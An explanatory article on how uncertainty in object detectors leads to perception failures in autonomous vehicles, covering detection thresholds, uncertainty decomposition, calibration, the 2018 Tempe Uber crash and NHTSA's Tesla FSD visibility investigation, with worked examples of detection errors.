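# How uncertainty causes perception failures in robots and autonomous vehicles

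## What a detector outputs and what it means for it to be uncertain

A perception failure occurs when a robot or self-driving vehicle misses an object, reports one that is not there, or gets a real object's class or location wrong. Most of these machines find obstacles with an object detector, a neural network that gives a class, a box and a confidence score for each object it finds in a camera image or a lidar scan (a map of distances measured with laser pulses). Sensor data are often consistent with more than one interpretation because of fog, darkness, distance or an object unlike any in the training data. Uncertainty leads to failure when the machine acts as though only one interpretation were possible.

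### From the sensor to the brakes

A car's camera captures a frame of a street at night, with a pedestrian at the edge of a crosswalk. The detector turns the pixels into a list of boxes. The tracker links these boxes to boxes from earlier frames that seem to belong to the same objects, and estimates each object's speed and direction. A prediction component works out where the pedestrian could be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering and braking.

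McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe this chain and how errors pass along it. They estimate that a lidar with a range of about 100 metres, on a car travelling at 30 metres per second, leaves roughly 3.3 seconds for prediction. In a chain of separate components, the planner receives the detector's list of objects but not the image, so it will not plan around a pedestrian missing from that list. McAllister and colleagues favoured training the whole chain as one network, but with readable outputs at each stage so that engineers could still find faults.

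### Boxes, scores and the detection threshold

For a camera image, a box is usually four numbers: the x and y coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. Lidar detectors add depth and heading. To produce confidence scores, the network first computes an unbounded number for each class, called the logit z. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts each logit separately to a score between 0 and 1. A softmax converts the logits of all classes together, dividing e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes, so that the scores add up to 1.

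The network produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects, so software discards every box whose score falls below the detection threshold. Many detectors then remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next highest remaining box. When two people walk close together, this can delete the box around one of them. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step.

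The threshold engineers set determines which errors the vehicle makes. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) tested a common detector, YOLOv8, on a night-time crosswalk scene recorded from a real self-driving car. With the threshold at 0.1, the detector missed a pedestrian and a car. At 0.05 it found both, but it also reported ghost objects, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. On 1,484 test images of streets, lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.01 raised correct detections from 3,349 to 4,818 and ghosts from 938 to 1,864. The higher threshold had therefore discarded usable boxes for 1,469 real objects.

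To decide whether a detection is correct, testers compare its box with one that a human annotator drew. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the original, which is a common minimum for counting a detection as correct.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds. Testers rank the detections by confidence and go down the list, noting at each point the share of detections so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found so far (recall). AP is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a scene holds two objects, and the detector gives a correct box a score of 0.9, a wrong one 0.8 and another correct one 0.6. Precision is 1 when the first object is found and 2/3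 when the second is, so AP is their average, 0.83. If the scores were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, AP would still be 0.83, because it depends only on their order. A detector can therefore have a very high AP even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities.

AP also depends heavily on the overlap required. After training on extra, altered images, Sahu and colleagues' detector scored more than 0.6 when an overlap of 0.5 was enough, but only 0.407 when AP was averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

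### Uncertainty about class and position

Predictive uncertainty is how widely the possible true answers spread, given the input and what the model has learned. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) explains that for a detector, this uncertainty applies to both the class and the box. For example, an object may clearly be a pedestrian, but its distance could be 20 metres or 24. Or the box may fit tightly around something that could be either a cyclist or a signpost. An ordinary detector outputs a class with a score and a box with no margin of error. A probabilistic detector also outputs a spread for the box's coordinates.

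Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. For example, a distant car may return only a few lidar points, or a camera image taken at night may be too dark to show what is in it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Feng and colleagues give the example of a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in western Europe. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training on more photographs of tricycles should help a model recognise them, whereas a car in fog has to slow down or carry another sensor.

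The standard way to put numbers on the two uses entropy, a measure of spread. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Now run several models on the same input, which makes them an ensemble, and average their outputs. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two terms:

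entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information.

The average entropy serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information measures how far the models disagree, is zero only when they all give the same probability, and serves as the epistemic part. Suppose four models each output a probability that a box contains a pedestrian:

| Outputs of the four models | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
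|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If four models each give a probability of 0.5 that a box contains an object, this suggests that the image is too blurred for any model to tell. If two models output 0.99 and two output 0.01, the average and the total entropy are the same, but nearly all of the entropy comes from disagreement between the models, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If all four output 0.99 but the box contains only a shadow, all four are wrong, yet the total entropy is close to zero.

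Uncertainty about position is calculated the same way, with variance in place of entropy. If two models put a pedestrian at 20 metres and two at 24, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average variance is 1 square metre and the variance of the four estimates is 4. The total is 5 square metres, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the entropy and variance formulas are one law applied to two measures of loss.

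### How clean is the split?

The terms aleatoric and epistemic come from older work on probability, and the entropy formula comes from work on choosing informative experiments. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, did much to popularize the distinction in computer vision. They trained networks to estimate depth from a single photograph. When they used the whole training set instead of a quarter of it, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on the whole set on indoor photographs from another dataset, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance hardly changed. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

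Their results for a second task, labeling every pixel of a street scene, fit the expected pattern less well. On indoor images, the network's epistemic measure grew almost ninefold, as expected, but its aleatoric measure also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264.

Larger tests have since made the separation look worse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic parts rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also scarce in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), a position paper, cites several experiments in which the aleatoric part was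 better than the epistemic part at identifying unfamiliar images, the reverse of what the definitions suggest. These results are for image classification, and the figures for a driving detector could differ.

Many papers call uncertainty epistemic if more training data would remove it. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can contradict the entropy formula. In his example, all training data come from one condition, where the labels are coin flips. In a second condition, the label depends on a hidden fact that the training data contain no information about. The formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty in the second condition as epistemic, yet no amount of data from the first condition reduces it, while a single example from the second removes it. Similarly, a fleet that drives only by day could record for years without learning to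 recognise a particular hazard at night.

Measuring additional features of the scene can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, so uncertainty that is irreducible for a camera in fog may be reducible for a camera with radar. Uncertainty labelled aleatoric can also come from the model. In a simulated task in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, very small networks remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 training examples. Anyone using the standard labels would have attributed the excess to noise in the data, but larger networks removed it.

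Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) report a more dangerous version in a position paper that calls epistemic estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete". They trained an ensemble on a curve that had almost no noise in one region but was hard to learn there, and the models made a systematic error in that region. The error appeared in the ensemble's estimate of noise, while its epistemic estimate stayed low where it should have been high.

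In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the split between the two. They object that the two terms cover at least four things: the spread of a model's predictions, how much that spread would shrink with new data, how accurate the model is, and how scattered the data are. They also argue that mutual information only estimates the reducible part of the uncertainty, sometimes poorly. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues have defended the split, arguing that it makes sense once one states which of the data, the sensors or the model may change. That defence seems right for the concepts, but it does not make the estimates reliable, so low mutual information does not prove that a detector has seen enough tricycles.

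### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 per cent chance

A softmax or sigmoid function keeps a detector's scores between 0 and 1, but only training can make them match how often the detector is right. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores that minimise this loss are the true frequencies.

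Real training falls well short of those conditions. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and then lower the loss further by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* includes a small experiment with known true probabilities. With only 200 training examples, confidence rose steadily with network width, and beyond a certain width the predictions moved further from the true probabilities. In a related run, more data made a network less certain and brought its predictions closer to the truth, so falling uncertainty is not evidence that a model has improved.

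A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often its detections are correct, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Feng and colleagues note that network scores are often not calibrated. When a detector is found to be calibrated, that result applies to the particular set of data it was tested on.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and what the vehicle meets in use, removes even that assurance. Training does not directly constrain the logits for images unlike the training images, but the network still computes them. A sigmoid turns a logit of 4 into a score of 0.98 and a logit of 8 into 0.9997, even if the network was never trained on an example of the object. Softmax scores must also add up to 1 over the network's classes, so a tricycle that belongs to none of those classes still gets scores that total 1. If most of the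 score goes to "background", the detector misses the tricycle with high confidence.

### Two routes from uncertainty to failure

In some failures, the system estimates its uncertainty but no later component uses the estimate. McAllister and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that is about to turn across the path of a self-driving one. The perception component detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction component receives no sign of a turn. If it passes on probabilities, its best guess is still wrong, but the output includes some probability that the car is in the turning lane, so the planner can slow down in case it turns. McAllister and colleagues therefore wanted every component to accept and pass on probabilities, with no hard decision at the output of perception. As far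 as they knew, nobody had yet studied how scene prediction could use uncertain input.

The detection threshold is a hard decision of this kind. A threshold of 0.1 discards a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.08, so the planner receives the same input as it would for an empty patch of road.

In other failures, the system is wrong but reports high confidence. This happens when four models all output 0.99 for a shadow, or when a network confidently scores a tricycle as background. Passing the probabilities to later stages does not help, because the probabilities are wrong. Kendall and Gal cited the fatal 2016 crash as an example. By their account, a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that the system might have avoided disaster if it had assigned high uncertainty to that error.

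These two kinds of failure need different fixes. When the detector reports uncertainty but the rest of the system doesn't use it, the fault is in the interfaces and the planner. Correcting it has a drawback, because a planner that reacts to every low score will also brake for objects that aren't there. Confident errors require better training data, a better estimate of uncertainty, or a separate check on the detector.

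When a detector misses a pedestrian, engineers can often tell where the failure occurred by replaying the recorded frame at a lower score threshold. If a box appears around the pedestrian, the network had detected something and the software discarded it. If no box appears at any threshold, the output contained no sign of uncertainty that the software could have used. The distinction is less clear when the score is very low. A score of 0.05 for a pedestrian indicates slight uncertainty, but read as a probability it also means 95 per cent confidence that nobody is there.

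## What crash investigations show about uncertain perception

Anyone who wants to replay a recorded frame at a lower threshold needs the recording and the software, and usually only the manufacturer has both. Everyone else depends on official crash records. In the United States, many of the useful ones come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The NTSB investigates individual accidents and recommends changes, without assigning blame. NHTSA looks for defects that affect a whole model or fleet, and can press the manufacturer for a recall.

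Public records of crash investigations differ greatly in detail. After a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB published the labels the car's software had given her, timed to a tenth of a second. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust since 2024, but so far it has released only a few pages of findings and a long list of questions.

### Tempe: one pedestrian, many labels

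On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The main record of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds detail about the software.

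The car carried a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. Its software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object. It then predicted where the object would go. From the car's data, the NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
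| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
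| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) from where it would hit her. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search of the logs for fault codes would have found nothing wrong.

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal; a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, as though a new object had appeared. A single position gives no velocity, so after most changes the software treated the pedestrian as stationary. This happened at 4.2 seconds before impact, several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.6 and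 1.5 seconds. A person walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 6 metres between the first detection and the label change at 1.5 seconds. If the software had kept her positions together, they would have formed a line across the road.

When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software combined that short history with the usual goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and wrongly predicted that she would travel up the lane beside the car.

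The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", because an unknown object has no typical behaviour. It treated such an object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. This works for a traffic cone, but here the software didn't know where a pedestrian crossing the road was going and wrongly predicted that she would stay still. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

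Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict that one would cross only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian while it measured their velocity.

Much of this fits the first route to failure, in which a system has signs of its own uncertainty but later components do not use them. A label that changes several times in about a second is such a sign, but the prediction component treated each new label as certain. The published table lists labels without confidence scores, so it does not show whether "vehicle" and "other" had nearly equal scores or whether each had a high score when it was assigned.

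Passing on the label probabilities would not have solved the problem by itself. If the software had split the probability between "vehicle" and "other", it would have predicted that the object was either driving up the next lane or stationary. Neither of these likely predictions had the pedestrian crossing in front of the car, so this part of the failure was a confident error. The software needed to keep her past positions when the label changed, as Uber's did after the crash. Some trackers also keep several possible classes for the same object at once.

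### The second that Uber reserved for false alarms

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software verified the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Action suppression was therefore a response to uncertain perception. The engineers knew that the software could not reliably tell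 a real emergency from a false one, and they chose a rule that protected against false alarms but delayed braking for real hazards.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. These rules worked badly together because an emergency was defined as a situation that already required braking beyond those limits, and the car had even less room to stop after the delay. The software could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for instance because the object had moved.

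In Tempe, the situation had not eased, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The room the software needed can be calculated from the limits, although this calculation is not the NTSB's. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s.

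- Time to reach full braking: 7 / 5 = 1.4 s
- Distance covered in that time: 19.3 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 24.7 m
- Speed at the end of it: 19.3 − 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 14.4 m/s
- Distance from there to a stop: 14.4² / (2 × 7) = 14.8 m

The car needed about 40 metres to stop within its own limits. It covered that distance in about 2 seconds at that speed, so it would have had to start braking roughly 2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle" and predicted a path along the next lane. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency.

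The same arithmetic shows which of Uber's choices mattered most once the emergency had begun. In each row below, the car starts to brake at 1.2 seconds with no suppression:

| Braking | Distance to stop | Speed after 22 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | 40 m | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ (Uber's later jerk limit) | 30 m | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 18 mph |
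| 9 m/s² at once | 21 m | 0 |

The last row uses the local police estimate that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. This leaves a margin of little more than a metre, which a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up. The calculation does not account for the car already slowing slightly for a turn ahead, which would lower the speed in the first row by about 3 mph.

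Action suppression mattered less than it appears to from the timeline. With the jerk limit still in place, braking a second earlier would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or middle thirties, because braking force would still have been increasing when the car reached the pedestrian. The car lost most of its chance to avoid the crash more than 1.2 seconds before impact, while the software was resetting its track of her.

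### The operator, the company and the disabled brakes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than perception, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last downward glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, so it covered every row of the timeline except the final one. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

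It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's transportation department supervised automated vehicle testing too little.

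These findings bear on perception because Uber relied on the operator to deal with the software's errors. Its engineers expected false alarms and left real emergencies to the operator, who would get an alert only after the software had suppressed braking for a second. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

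Volvo later simulated what its factory system would have done, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the car slowed enough to give her time to walk clear, a possibility that the stopping distances above do not account for. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is weak evidence of how the factory system would have performed with uncertain detections at night.

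When Uber resumed public-road testing in December 2018, it had changed most of the design choices described here. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber dropped action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber also ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version correctly labelled the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

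This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs much less room to stop and the software can wait longer before deciding.

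### Tesla: late and missing alerts in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when conditions have degraded the cameras' view and to alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. It is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether perception is reliable.

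NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings of the preliminary evaluation, and an NHTSA summary with the same title explains why the agency upgraded the case.

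The alleged defect is the monitor's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" when visibility is poor. NHTSA lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency then found additional crashes in Tesla's answers. These happened in similar conditions, again with late or missing alerts, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

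Those findings cover several different failures. If FSD loses track of a car it had been following, the earlier detections are a reason to expect that the car is still there, and the planner could slow down. If FSD never detects the car, only the monitor can warn that a road that looks empty in the output may not be. A late alert means that the monitor eventually detected the problem, as Uber's software did 1.2 seconds before impact. If no alert comes, the monitor has missed the problem without signaling any uncertainty, just as the detector did. NHTSA lists these possibilities with "and/or" and does not give the number of crashes in each group, so readers cannot tell which failure was the most common.

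Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. Tesla estimated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's stated concern applies to the monitor both before and after the update.

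Tesla has also described a technique called direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company said the technique eliminated the degradation that glare causes. The investigation also covers fog and airborne dust, which that claim did not address.

### What NHTSA asked, and what became of it

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests are useful even without the answers because they in effect list what an investigator needs to know about a runtime monitor. For each kind of poor visibility, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to disengage. The agency also asked what confidence threshold triggers each alert and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the monitor's software, Legacy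 Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how often each version raised correct alarms, raised false alarms and failed to raise an alarm when one was due.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A monitor that detects fog can still fail if the driver does not notice the message.

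Another request involves the same tradeoff as action suppression in Tempe. It covers every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. The harm from such changes may appear only in the rare cases where the object is real.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for all material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title has attracted attention in the wider dispute over whether cameras are enough, but the letter does not quote the document, and the title alone is poor evidence of the document's conclusions.

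Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, alert thresholds and false detections. By early December 2026, it appears that the answers had not been published, no recall had been issued and the case had not been closed, so the defect remains an allegation.

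### The limits of crash records

Much of the evidence in the Tesla case may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one Tesla response has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks the same protection for marked material in its presentation on direct photon counting. Tesla's December 2025 request concerns data on 22 reported incidents, and its March 2026 request concerns data on eight. Companies have legitimate trade secrets, but outsiders would need these kinds of records to tell whether a system missed an object or gave an alert too late.

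The crash counts are also unreliable. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would also require the distance those cars drove in poor visibility. In its July letter, NHTSA requested monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

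A record that automation was engaged during a crash does not show that perception failed. The car may have detected everything correctly and then planned badly, or another driver may have caused the crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on crashes in federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

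Uber's fleet history illustrates the second possibility. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Many of these were probably the other drivers' mistakes, but a car that brakes suddenly for an object that isn't there is also likely to be hit from behind. The NTSB summary of these incidents does not give a reason for any of the cars slowing down.

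The official cause can also hide a perception failure. Anyone who sorted crash reports by probable cause would file Tempe under driver distraction and miss the table of labels the software gave the pedestrian. The NTSB could publish that table because Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. The group that prepared the technical report also included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and a Volvo director. This gave investigators access to people who understood the software, but left them dependent on the companies for much of their information.

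## The kinds of detection error and what each does to obstacle avoidance

In Tempe, Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian, repeatedly changed the classification and recognised the danger too late. These errors have separate causes, and a vehicle reacts differently to each. The table lists seven errors that an investigator can look for by comparing the detector's output with the recording frame by frame.

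| Error | Uncertainty that usually produces it | How it arises | What the vehicle or robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Aleatoric if the object is dark, distant or half hidden; epistemic if it is unfamiliar | The object's score stays below the detection threshold, or duplicate removal deletes its box | Treats the space as free and may hit the object |
| Ghost object | Aleatoric for shadows and reflections; epistemic for unfamiliar backgrounds | Part of the background scores above the threshold | Brakes for nothing (phantom braking) or swerves |
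| Wrong class | Aleatoric if too few pixels show the object; epistemic if it resembles a class from training | Another class gets the highest score | Forecasts the wrong motion |
| Displaced or wrongly sized box | Mostly aleatoric, from blurred or hidden edges | The network misplaces one or more edges of the box | Misjudges distance or width, so it brakes late or clips the obstacle |
| Late detection | Mostly aleatoric, and shrinking as the object gets closer | The score passes the threshold only at short range, or the tracker waits for confirmation | Brakes hard, or too late |
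| Flicker between frames | Either kind, when two answers have similar scores | Small changes in the image push a score back and forth across the threshold, or swap the top two classes | Loses the object's speed and may brake and release repeatedly |
| Wrong confidence score on a usable detection | Often epistemic, but training can also distort scores | Training has pushed scores towards 0 or 1, or the score depends on the size of the box | Discards a real object or relies too much on a poor detection |

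One event can count as several kinds of error. If a detector draws a box around a pedestrian that has an overlap of 0.4 with the true box, standard scoring counts both a missed object and a ghost object, although the car would probably have slowed down. Tests that score each image separately cannot reveal late detection or flicker, because these errors only show up across a sequence of images.

### How the errors arise and what follows

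A detector can come close to missing objects it was trained to find. Many detectors, including the widely used Faster R-CNN, have a "background" class in their softmax. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, report that background gets a higher probability than the correct class even for familiar objects. The software still reports these objects because it ignores the background score and compares each of the other scores with a threshold. A slightly darker image can then be enough to make the detector miss the object.

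Ghosts can have high scores too. Dhamija and colleagues show a plain background that a detector labelled as a train with a score of 0.86. But ghosts tend to be less stable than real detections. When Sahu and colleagues changed the colours of each detected object and ran the detector again, the ghosts' scores varied about four times as much as those of real objects, and their box heights varied about eleven times as much.

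At a threshold of 0.25, discarding unstable detections removed about 32 per cent of the ghosts and 5 per cent of the correct detections. Sahu and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 0.01 and allowed slightly more variation. This left 4,156 correct detections and 908 ghosts, which was more correct detections and fewer ghosts than the detector produced at 0.25 without the check. The method processed only five images per second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 4 metres between results.

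A classification error matters most when it changes the object's predicted motion. *OpenGAN* (2021) includes a street scene in which a network labelled a stroller as a motorcycle. A planner using this label could predict that the stroller would move at traffic speed. Confusing a van with a small truck would usually do less harm, because they are similar in size and follow similar paths.

Flicker can turn into late detection. Suppose a tracker reports an object only after three detections in a row, to keep out ghosts, and the camera delivers 10 frames per second. An object that the detector finds in every frame needs three frames. If the detector finds it in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average wait is

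(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) p³) frames.

Suppose a tracker confirms an object only after three consecutive detections, and the detector has a 0.6 chance of finding the object in each frame. If misses are independent, confirmation takes about nine frames on average, compared with three for a perfect detector. At 20 m/s and ten frames per second, the car travels 12 metres during the six additional frames. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so some objects would take much longer to confirm. Trackers with a looser rule, such as three detections in five frames, confirm real objects sooner but also accept more false detections.

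A wrong confidence score causes errors in later components. If a correct box scores too low, the threshold discards it and the object is missed. If the score is too high, software that combines camera and radar data may give the camera too much weight. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) cites earlier findings that confidence depends on the size and position of the box, so a score of 0.6 may not be equally reliable for a nearby car and a distant one.

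### What three pixels do to a distance

A single camera does not measure distance directly. If the software assumes how tall an object really is, it can calculate the distance from the height of the box:

distance = focal length × object height / box height.

The focal length, in pixels, measures how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the detection box around a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres is 1,000 × 1.7 / 50 = 34 pixels high. A box 3 pixels too tall gives a calculated distance of 45.9 metres, and one 3 pixels too short gives 54.8 metres.

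| True distance | Correct box height | Calculated distance, box 3 pixels too tall | Calculated distance, box 3 pixels too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 68 pixels | 23.9 m | 26.2 m |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 45.9 m | 54.8 m |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 85.0 m | 121.4 m |

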